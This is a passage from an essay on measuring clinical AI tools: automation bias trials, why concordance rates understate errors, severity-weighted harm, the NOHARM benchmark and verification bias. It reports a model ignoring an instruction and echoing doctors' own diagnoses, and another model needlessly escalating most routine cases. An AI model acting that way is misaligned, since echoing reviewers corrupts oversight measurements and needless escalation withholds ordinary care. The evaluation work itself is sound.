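Doctors were more willing to change their minds in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75% with ordinary reference tools and 82% after seeing the model's answer. Those who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance. Answering first took 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for seeing the model's answer first, a difference that was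 statistically significant only when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

In breast screening, two radiologists may review each mammogram independently. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes software replacing one of them, which saves a reading. Adding a second person to a one-person review doubles the reading time. Neither arrangement catches an error that both readers make.

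A doctor who reviews the AI's outputs after they have been acted on can check a batch of cases in one sitting, sometimes with later test results that can make the verdict more reliable than one given beforehand. But errors are caught later, and rejecting an output then means phoning the patient and undoing a treatment, which a busy reviewer may be reluctant to do over a doubtful case.

### Protecting the patient and measuring the tool

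Showing doctors the model's answer before they form their own may be best for patients but worst for measuring the tool. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to actual care. A hospital that cared only about its current patients might therefore choose that order, but it would have no record of what the doctors would have decided alone and could not tell a considered approval from an automatic one.

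Hiding the output until the doctor's decision is final gives the cleanest measurement, but then a correct warning cannot help the patient. Letting the doctor decide first and revise afterwards is a reasonable compromise, provided that the software also produces its output without using the doctor's answer. In the same trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it did not follow that instruction. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the input included them, and 3% of the time when it did not.

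In such a system, the concordance rate (the share of outputs with which a reviewer agrees) would look excellent, partly because the model was copying the reviewer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence in simulations with eight models, where it sometimes benefited the patient and sometimes did not. A hospital can keep this influence out of its measurements by storing the model's answer before the doctor types anything.

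A hospital could also show doctors the tool's output first in nine cases out of ten and have them decide before seeing it in the remaining tenth, which the software picks at random. Those randomly chosen cases give an estimate of how often an independent doctor disagrees with the tool, and they take only a little extra time.

### What a count of disagreements leaves out

Let e be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, and d the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers then record disagreement because of real errors on a share e × d of all outputs.

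Suppose the system's error rate (e) is 4% and clinicians reviewing its outputs catch 50% of the errors (d). Of 1,000 outputs, 40 are wrong. The reviewers catch 20 of these and approve the other 20. If they make no other objections, the record shows 20 disagreements and a concordance rate of 98%. Anyone who took the 2% disagreement rate for the error rate would underestimate errors by half.

The trend can be even more misleading. If the reviewers get tired and d falls to 25%, recorded disagreement drops to 1% and concordance rises to 99%, but 30 wrong outputs in every 1,000 from the same software now pass review, up from 20. A hospital that required 99% concordance before relaxing its checks would then relax them because its reviewers had become worse at catching errors.

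Reviewers also reject some correct outputs, either by mistake or because they prefer a different answer. If f is the share of correct outputs they reject, total recorded disagreement is e × d + (1 − e) × f. Two hypothetical tools illustrate how much is hidden when only this total is reported.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs (e) | 4% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers catch (d) | 50% | 95% |
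| Right outputs that reviewers reject (f) | 2% | 3% |
| Recorded disagreement | 3.92% | 3.92% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers approve, as a share of all outputs | 2% | 0.05% |

Both tools have a concordance rate of about 96%, yet reviewers approve 40 times as many wrong outputs from tool A as from tool B. Any concordance rate is ambiguous in this way, including those from the prescribing pilots in Utah. Resolving the ambiguity requires a third person able to judge, in each disputed case, whether the software or the reviewer was right.

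That third judgement gives the confirmed errors, e × d, but not e. To find e, the hospital must also estimate d or have someone recheck a sample of the outputs that reviewers approved.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Experiments estimate something close to d by giving people advice that the researchers know to be wrong. In the best-known one in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

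*Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the gap between right and wrong suggestions may reflect help from the right ones, since the figures don't show how the radiologists did without any suggestion. Even so, the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

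Language models produce a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

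The group given correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given wrong recommendations in half its cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger.

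Neither experiment recorded what each person thought before seeing the advice, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answers with links to its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

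In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the software was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). That rate excludes cases where the physician also started out wrong. The study's counts imply 44 such decisions, none of which ended with the right answer. Physicians therefore finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the software was wrong, or about a third. In some of the others, the physician may have rejected the software's answer for a different wrong one, which would count as a disagreement but wouldn't help anyone.

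Results from pathology show how much the choice of denominator matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In 67 cases, specialists moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the software, and 38 of those changes replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7% (38 of 560). But the software's advice was correct in many of the 560 cases, so specialists must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice.

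A larger trial found a low rate of harm, mainly because the model was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and that 12 of these met its strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The model was wrong in only 120 observations, so this harm occurred in about a tenth of them.

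Experience seems to help, though how much varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers looked at brain scans on which the software had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 of them unremarkable without the software but only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, too few to overturn the mammography result, in which even experienced readers were swayed.

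These figures all come from tests in which no patient's care depended on the answer. In some of them, wrong advice was also far more common than a hospital would tolerate, at 30% in the mammography experiment and 50% in the Pakistani trial. A reviewer who sees one wrong output in 25 has more reason to trust the tool and more chance of getting bored, so d could be lower on a real ward.

### Findings that the tool leaves out

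In most of these experiments, researchers planted false information for the reviewer to notice. There is much less evidence about how often reviewers catch omissions, which leave nothing false on the page.

In the veterinary study, the software gave each possible finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike on the X-ray. Yet radiologists who saw the software's output from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored 60–65% and only 20% of those that scored 55–59%. Radiologists who decided before seeing it reported 40% and 25%. The missing flag seems to have discouraged radiologists from reporting findings they might otherwise have included, more so when they saw the output first.

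The effect is not firmly established, since the two groups reported almost the same share of all unflagged findings, 7% and 8%. But the radiologists' changes to their initial answers are another sign of it. Of the 70 answers they changed, 18 were findings they withdrew when they saw that the software had not flagged them. Fogliato and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 were real.

Written summaries can make omissions even harder to notice. In a study of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, the chatbot interviewed actors playing patients and wrote up the case for a physician. In one case it left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician who read only the summary would have found the argument sound. The full transcript was on the same screen, but reading it uses up some of the time the summary was meant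 to save. The transcript also can't give a reviewer the answers to questions the chatbot never asked, and it asked about only 64% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' checklist. The clinicians in the comparison groups covered fewer, and no doctor would be expected to ask about all of them.

Reviewers therefore need a way to assess the case independently of the tool's output, such as looking at the original scan or spending a few minutes with the patient. Even then, they review only the cases that reach them, so cases for which the tool produced no output need a separate check.

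### Ways to catch more

There is some evidence for asking reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the software's. On the findings where experts tend to agree, the veterinary radiologists who decided first were right 66% of the time when the software was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the software was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. These differences are small, but because the software was usually right, those who decided first were slightly less accurate overall on these findings. A first judgement also leaves a record, which is a stronger reason to ask for one.

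Showing reviewers the software's reasons, a popular remedy, may backfire. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on AI second opinions, cites two experiments. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

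Links to sources had a similar effect in the dermatology study. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no source supported the software's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the sources, so the questions with convincing ones may have been harder. Still, physicians who checked a reference and found it persuasive were doing what a careful reviewer should do, and it did not help them keep the right answer.

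Warnings about doubtful cases look more promising. A 2026 follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may spot these more easily than errors that language models tend to make. If the other models shared a mistake, they could give it a green light and make physicians more likely to accept it.

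Workload limits and rotation are sensible on general grounds, but none of these experiments tested them. The nearest evidence is from *Stuck on Suggestions*, which found that time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred (about 7%) but made the resulting errors larger. Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that a tool with many false alarms quickly overloads its reviewers. They propose having a more capable model screen doubtful cases before any reach a person. This saves effort, but nobody sees the cases that the second model wrongly dismisses.

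A hospital can use the experimental method as a routine check by mixing a few cases with known wrong outputs into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into scans of real bags. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the estimate of d, the share of errors caught, is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%. If confirmed disagreement is 2%, dividing it by d gives an estimated error rate of 4%, with a range of 3.1% to 5.7% across that interval.

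The calculation holds only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, and reviewers catch only a quarter of the real errors, the true rate is 8%. The planted errors should therefore imitate errors the tool has made and include omissions, such as a draft report with a finding deleted. The system must also block every planted output from reaching a patient, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers who know about the scheme may pay more attention, which protects patients, but the estimate of d then holds only while the scheme continues.

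Recording a reason for each override helps to sort real errors from matters of taste. Reasons for agreeing can also be informative, because two clinicians who agree with a tool may be giving very different evidence about it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reread mammograms after seeing the software's output and explained any change. When they changed the rating, their reasons were fairly evenly split between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the software than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the software.

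The third judgement on disputed cases works best when the adjudicator doesn't know which answer came from the software. To hide the source from evaluators in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) cut the software's and the doctors' lists of diagnoses to the same length and put both sets of treatment plans into one template. When evaluators guessed which was which, they were right 59% of the time, not clearly better than chance. A hospital could also mix in some cases on which the reviewer and the tool agreed, so that the adjudicator can't assume every case is disputed.

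Adjudication can give the wrong answer. In the veterinary study, 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled each X-ray beforehand, but they agreed only moderately, partly because the researchers had picked difficult images. A later test or operation that settles the diagnosis is a better standard than a third opinion.

### Physicians overseeing AMIE

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic language model, that interviews patients by text chat but may not give individual medical advice. It writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced physician then reads and edits the note and decides whether to send the message. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the researchers compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants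 and less experienced physicians doing the same job. The overseeing physicians did not know who or what had written each note.

Overseeing AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The physicians sent AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 93% of scenarios. They believed about 40% of note sections needed a clinically significant edit.

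Other physicians then compared the diagnoses before and after editing, and judged that the edits had improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits to the less experienced physicians' notes improved the diagnosis in 12. AMIE's original diagnoses were better, so edits had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse. In the formula, e was small enough that needless changes outweighed useful ones.

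The study's design may explain some of the result. The overseeing physicians had no training for the task and could not question the patient themselves. Many of their edits removed invented details or added advice about urgent care. These edits matter to patients, but a rating of the diagnosis does not capture them. Vedadi and colleagues found that the physicians consistently corrected the invented details.

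In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment between April and November 2025, while a physician watched every conversation live. The physician had to step in if there was a danger of harm, if the chat caused the patient serious distress, or if the patient asked to stop. The physician never had to step in for any of these reasons, but did speak to the patient on three occasions, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct a date.

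The absence of stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Having a physician supervise every chat is far too expensive for routine use, so it suits only the first patients. Google is now running a larger nationwide randomised study of AMIE with the telehealth company Included Health.

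Test scores don't justify keeping a human reviewer. In the dermatology study, the counts imply that the software alone was right in about 87% of decisions, more than the physicians were with its help. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. But written cases include everything relevant, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and knows what the patient will agree to. In the Boston study, evaluators who didn't know the source rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's, though similar in safety. Review also keeps an accountable person in a position to stop an action, and even a reviewer who catches only half of the serious errors protects the patients those errors would have affected.

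Mandatory review can catch errors only if it takes place. The treating clinicians in Boston were supposed to receive AMIE's summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they'd had no chance to read it. Before a hospital counts an approval as evidence, it should therefore check its logs to see whether the reviewer opened the case and for how long.

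## Weighing errors by the harm they can do

Better review helps a hospital count a tool's errors more reliably, but in a simple count, a needless blood test and a fatal overdose are one error each. The hospital can distinguish them by giving each kind of error a severity weight, a number for how much it counts relative to another kind. Accuracy also weights errors, but it gives every error the same weight of 1.

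### Two tools and 1,000 cases

Suppose a hospital runs the same 1,000 cases through two tools that propose treatments. Tool X makes 30 minor errors, such as proposing an unnecessary blood test, and no severe ones. Tool Y makes 6 minor errors and 4 severe ones, such as proposing a drug to which the patient is dangerously allergic. X is 97% accurate and Y is 99%.

If a minor error counts 1 and a severe error counts w, the harm from X is 30 and the harm from Y is 6 + 4w, so Y is worse when w is greater than 6. Most people would consider a potentially fatal allergic reaction more than six times as bad as a needless blood test, and would therefore choose X even though it makes three times as many errors.

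For any number of error types, expected harm is H = Σ fₖ × wₖ, where fₖ is how often error type k occurs and wₖ is its severity weight. With a weight of 20 for severe errors, the harm per 1,000 cases is 30 for X and 86 for Y.

An error does no harm if someone catches it in time, so we add a term to the formula: H = Σ fₖ × (1 − cₖ) × wₖ, where cₖ is the chance that a reviewer, a pharmacist or the patient catches an error of type k in time. Suppose doctors who review every proposal in advance catch 90% of severe errors but only 30% of minor ones, which are easier to overlook.

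| Harm per 1,000 cases, with w = 20 | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every proposal in advance | 21 | 12.2 |
| Nobody catches errors in time | 30 | 86 |

Y is the safer tool while doctors review everything. If the hospital then drops the advance review, the harm from Y rises sevenfold, although the software hasn't changed. A hospital considering lighter checks should calculate harm using the interception rates it expects under those checks. The 90% interception rate in this example is also optimistic, given how often people accepted wrong advice in the experiments on automation bias. Silent false negatives have almost no chance of being intercepted at any stage.

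### How many false alarms one caught case is worth

An alert tool makes two kinds of error, false alarms and missed cases. Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, weighs one against the other in a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The threshold probability, p, is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. Suppose a doctor thinks it just worthwhile to examine a patient with a 5% risk of sepsis. Among 20 such patients, on average one has sepsis and 19 don't, so the doctor accepts 19 needless examinations to find one case. Here p/(1 − p) is 1/19, so each false positive offsets 1/19 of a true positive.

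In the sepsis example, the original setting caught 120 of 200 cases with 380 false alarms, and the more sensitive setting caught 160 with 1,440 false alarms. The table shows the net benefit of each setting per 10,000 stays, where one unit is the benefit of catching one sepsis case without any false alarms.

| Threshold probability | False alarms that one caught case is worth | Original setting | More sensitive setting | Alert for every patient |
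|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 100 | 84 | −316 |
| 2% | 49 | 112 | 131 | 0 |

The sensitive setting finds 40 more cases than the original but raises 1,060 more false alarms, or 26.5 for each extra case. A hospital should choose the sensitive setting if it would accept more than 26.5 false alarms to find one more case, and otherwise keep the original. Software that never sounds an alert has a net benefit of zero, even though it was more accurate than the working tool.

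Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities so that each hospital can find the result for the threshold it uses. The range matters because a small change in the threshold can affect many patients. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) proposed *RISED*, a set of tests for decision-support models, and found that shifting the threshold could reverse up to 49% of a model's decisions on records from American hospital patients with diabetes.

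Net benefit is the expected harm formula in another form. Because the number of patients with sepsis is fixed, the setting with the highest net benefit also has the least expected harm when a missed case counts as 1 and a false alarm as p/(1 − p). Net benefit therefore treats all missed cases as equally harmful. Like the simpler measures, it ignores whether an alert came in time to help. It also gives the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, although staff may have stopped responding by then.

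Unlike accuracy, a safety score that leaves out false alarms can favour excessive caution. Cortico (2026), a Canadian company that sells software to clinics, tested 11 language models on 250 simulated cases for its benchmark MedSafe-Dx. Gemini 3 Pro Preview most often included the right diagnosis in its top three (87.2%) but had the lowest safety pass rate (62.4%). GPT-5.2 had the highest safety pass rate (97.6%) but needlessly escalated 71% of routine cases. The pass rate evidently takes little account of needless escalation, so a program that sent everyone to hospital might score well.

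### Scales for grading harm

Hospitals had scales for grading harm long before they had AI. The index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, sorts medication errors into nine categories:

- A: circumstances that could lead to an error.
- B: an error that did not reach the patient.
- C and D: an error that reached the patient without causing harm. In D, staff had to monitor the patient or intervene to make sure of that.
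- E and F: temporary harm. In F, it put the patient in hospital or prolonged their stay.
- G: permanent harm.
- H: an error after which staff had to intervene to keep the patient alive.
- I: death.

The index grades errors by their actual outcome, which depends partly on luck and on who was checking. A tenfold overdose and a trivial slip both fall into category B if a pharmacist stops them. That is reasonable for an incident report but misleading for a decision to remove the pharmacist's check. Before such a decision, the hospital should also grade each intercepted error by the harm it would probably have done. The categories are ordered by severity but have no numerical values, so combining them into a total still requires choosing weights.

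The English NHS grades hazards before they cause harm. Standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. For each hazard, a team grades how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, then uses a matrix to convert the two grades into a risk rating. The example matrix in the standards' guidance has five grades of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and five of likelihood. Local organisations write the method into their own rules. For example, TEWV, an NHS trust in north-east England, includes a risk classification matrix as an appendix to its *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023).

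A team using the matrix would have found the problem with tool Y, because the team would have had to rate the allergy hazard separately from the needless blood tests. But the matrix's grades are broad, so one severe error in 1,000 cases and four in 1,000 could get the same rating. It also rates hazards one at a time and gives no total, so it can't show whether a tool with many moderate hazards is worse than one with a single serious hazard.

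Both standards are under review. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a stricter duty to comply and to bind software suppliers too. Under NHS guidance, manufacturers must follow DCB0129 even if they already meet ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices.

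In 11 focus groups NHS England held in 2025, participants wanted to keep mandatory standards but thought the current ones did not adequately cover AI or monitoring after launch. NHS England then consulted the public on whether the guidance should extend to AI and whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

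### Severe errors in the NOHARM study

NOHARM is a benchmark that grades language models' medical advice by the harm it could do. The first version, described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, ten in each of ten specialties. It lists 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as order a particular test, start a drug or send the patient to the emergency department.

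Three physicians rated each option on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings. The scale combined whether the option's expected benefit outweighed its expected harm and how severe the harm would be, under World Health Organization definitions, if a doctor took an inappropriate action or left out an appropriate one. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise moved it down to moderate or below.

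The researchers then compared the advice of 31 models with these ratings. The worst model made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. A program that reassured every patient and recommended nothing else would have done so in about 29% of cases, so all the models were safer than doing nothing.

Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 50.2% of all harmful errors but 76.6% of severe ones. Part of this imbalance comes from the cases themselves, since a program that chose options at random made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. The models still left out critical actions more often than chance would explain.

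Making a tool more selective can also make it less safe. Wu and colleagues measured restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value. Models with moderate restraint were the safest. The most restrained model, o3 mini, recommended everything important in only 28.2% of cases. When the researchers prompted GPT-5, another highly restrained model, to recommend more, its safety score rose. A developer who tunes a tool to avoid doubtful suggestions may therefore replace visible errors with more harmful omissions.

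Ordinary benchmark scores were a weak guide to safety. The safety score correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Each therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety. MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, had no significant correlation with safety. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer either.

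The 2026 version adds ten altered forms of each case, making 1,100 items, and explicitly weights mild harm at 1, moderate harm at 8 and severe harm at 24. In one example, a woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue the cancer drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to go ahead at a slower rate, with drugs to dampen the reaction. The second plan could have put her life at risk, although both sound medically reasonable.

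In this version, commercial tools that search medical sources before answering did better than general-purpose models. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Doximity Ask, an assistant for doctors, came first in a July test that also included OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected that a rigorous study would not allow re-tests. Wu and colleagues disclose that one company asked for a re-test because it had been updating its system, and they show both results.

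*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a different benchmark, cites a NOHARM result in which 20 language models and four clinical tools made severe errors in up to 24.6% of cases. Both the scoring and the set of models have changed since NOHARM's first version, so this result doesn't show that models have become more dangerous.

None of these percentages measures how often patients would be harmed. The cases were puzzling but mostly not urgent, and they came from outpatients at one academic centre. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the harm rates as rates of real clinical events. In practice, a doctor might reject the bad advice or order the missing test. In a randomised experiment within the later study, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, and AI assistance reduced the harm in their plans.

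### Disputes over the weights

Any weight is partly a value judgement. A patient who has watched a parent live with a stroke may fear a stroke more than a major bleed, and another patient may feel the opposite. The weights in NOHARM do not settle such questions. Wu and colleagues chose 1:8:24 because slightly different weights barely changed the ranking of models. That is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it does not show that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm.

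Often a hospital can decide without agreeing on an exact weight. In the example, it only has to decide whether a severe error is more than six times as bad as a minor one, so people who would say 50 or 500 reach the same answer. When people disagree about whether the weight should be above the break-even point, the hospital can try a range of weights. Suppose a third tool, Z, makes 10 minor errors and 1 severe one.

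| Weight of a severe error | Harm from X | Harm from Y | Harm from Z | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accuracy) | 30 | 10 | 11 | Y |
| 5 | 30 | 26 | 15 | Z |
| 10 | 30 | 46 | 20 | Z |
| 25 | 30 | 106 | 35 | X |
| 100 | 30 | 406 | 110 | X |

The ranking of X and Z reverses at a weight of 20. If everyone on the committee puts the weight between 30 and 100, they can choose X without agreeing on an exact weight. If their answers run from 10 to 50, their disagreement about values affects the choice, and more precise error rates won't resolve it. Y is the best choice only for someone who thinks a severe error is hardly worse than a minor one.

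Raters may also disagree about which errors are severe. In NOHARM, the three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the options that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. This is reassuring, but it somewhat overstates agreement because it excludes options of uncertain value and any case that one of its specialist reviewers rejected. Counting an error as severe only if all the raters do resolves every disagreement in the tool's favour. When deciding whether to extend the tool's authority, a hospital could calculate harm both that way and by counting an error as severe if any rater does. If the tool passes both ways, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

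Using language models as raters saves time, but they don't always agree. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a finding by Nasser that different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In NOHARM, the models that graded answers agreed with one another as closely as human graders did. The models' task was easier there, because physicians had already decided how harmful each option was and the models only had to find those options in the answer.

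The rarity of severe errors is a harder problem. Tool Y made four in 1,000 cases, but its true rate could plausibly be from about one to ten per 1,000. At a weight of 10, the harm from Y would be between about 17 and 108, compared with 30 for X if X really makes no severe errors. X may make them too, since if both tools were equally prone to severe errors, all four would still fall on the same tool one time in eight.

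Going back to accuracy as the measure would hide the uncertainty about severe errors without reducing it. To reduce it, the hospital can collect more cases, or count severe errors that reviewers intercepted as well as those that reached patients. It can also test the tool on high-risk cases, as NOHARM does in part by choosing clinically significant questions. Such a test produces enough severe errors to compare tools, but it does not show how often they would occur on an ordinary ward.

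The most serious moral objection to a weighted sum is that enough small gains can outweigh a death. Suppose that ending advance review would get 2,000 patients their prescriptions a day sooner and cause one more death. If the hospital has set the weight of a death at 1,000 one-day delays, the sum favours ending the review. Raising the weight to 10,000 reverses this result, but the sum would again favour ending the review in a hospital system where 20,000 patients got their prescriptions a day sooner and one more died.

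A sum also doesn't show who bears the harm. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a widely used risk score, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that steered Black patients away from extra care because it predicted health care spending, which was lower for people who had trouble getting care. In their own tests on the diabetes records, Bellibatlu and colleagues found a gap in AUC of 0.26 between groups of patients. A tool with such a gap could reduce total harm while increasing it for the group it serves worst, so the hospital should also calculate expected harm for each group.

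Absolute limits on specific severe errors answer much of the objection about deaths. For example, a hospital could refuse to promote any tool that has proposed a drug to a patient with a recorded dangerous allergy to it, however well the tool does otherwise. Tool Y would fail under this rule, and nobody would need to discuss how much weight to give the error. The hospital would use the weighted sum only to choose among tools that stay within the limits. Some limits can also serve as hard stops, which halt the tool and pass the case to a person.

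Zero is a sensible limit for severe errors that people can name in advance and software can check for, such as the recorded allergy. For other severe errors, a fairer limit is the rate in current care, because no test can prove that a tool never makes one, and doctors make them too. On 30 of the NOHARM cases, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher for safety than ten internal medicine physicians working without AI. The physicians had only the written case and may do better with a patient in front of them, but rejecting a tool for any severe error could still leave patients with more dangerous care.

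The limits must cover omissions as well as actions. Otherwise a tool could meet them all by recommending nothing. In NOHARM, recommending nothing caused severe harm more often than any of the models did.

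## Missed cases that nobody notices

A hospital can weigh or limit only the errors it knows about. Staff find out about false alarms because someone has to answer and dismiss them, but they may never find out about silent false negatives, where the tool fails to flag a patient it should have flagged and nobody else notices the problem.

Silent false negatives are unrelated to silent operation, and a tool in full use can produce them every day. Other safeguards catch some misses. If the sepsis software sends no alert but a nurse notices that the patient is confused and feverish and calls a doctor, the patient gets treated and someone can record the software's error. The same error might go unnoticed at night, when fewer staff are on the ward.

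When an alert tool silently misses a case of sepsis, the shift seems quiet. Staff treat the patient some hours late, and the record shows the diagnosis but not the missing alert. A silent false negative from an image tool is a scan wrongly marked normal, which goes to the bottom of the radiologist's list or, if the tool may report alone, straight back to the family doctor. Prescribing software can miss a case by approving a prescription. For example, it may renew a drug for a patient whose last blood test showed failing kidneys, when it should have passed the case to a doctor. The log shows a completed renewal, and a hospital that counts completed renewals will count this one as a success.

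### Two tools with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital is considering two sepsis tools, A and B (unrelated to those in earlier examples). Each runs on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have sepsis.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 380 | 320 |
| Ill patients flagged | 190 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 190 | 160 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
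| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |

Tools A and B each make 200 errors, so their accuracy is the same, but A misses 10 ill patients and B misses 40. B makes 30 fewer false alarms, which keeps the error totals equal. If doctors examine every flagged patient, they find that half the flags are right with either tool. The tools' negative predictive values are also similar.

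A hospital that ran both tools on the same patients would notice that A led to 30 more confirmed cases than B, but most hospitals run only one. With B alone, the staff would confirm 160 cases and could easily conclude that 160 patients had been ill. Even with both tools, the staff could not determine the total number of ill patients, because nobody would know how many both tools had missed.

### Verification bias and how to correct it

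The hospital in this example has checked only the patients its tool flagged to see whether they had the condition. This causes verification bias, the distortion that results when only some cases, usually the flagged ones, are checked. If nobody checks any unflagged patients, the records contain no false negatives, and both tools appear to have 100% sensitivity.

The bias was common in medicine long before AI. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a survey of 112 studies of medical tests in major journals, 54% of which had the bias. In an older survey of 145 studies, 26% had it without their authors recognising it.

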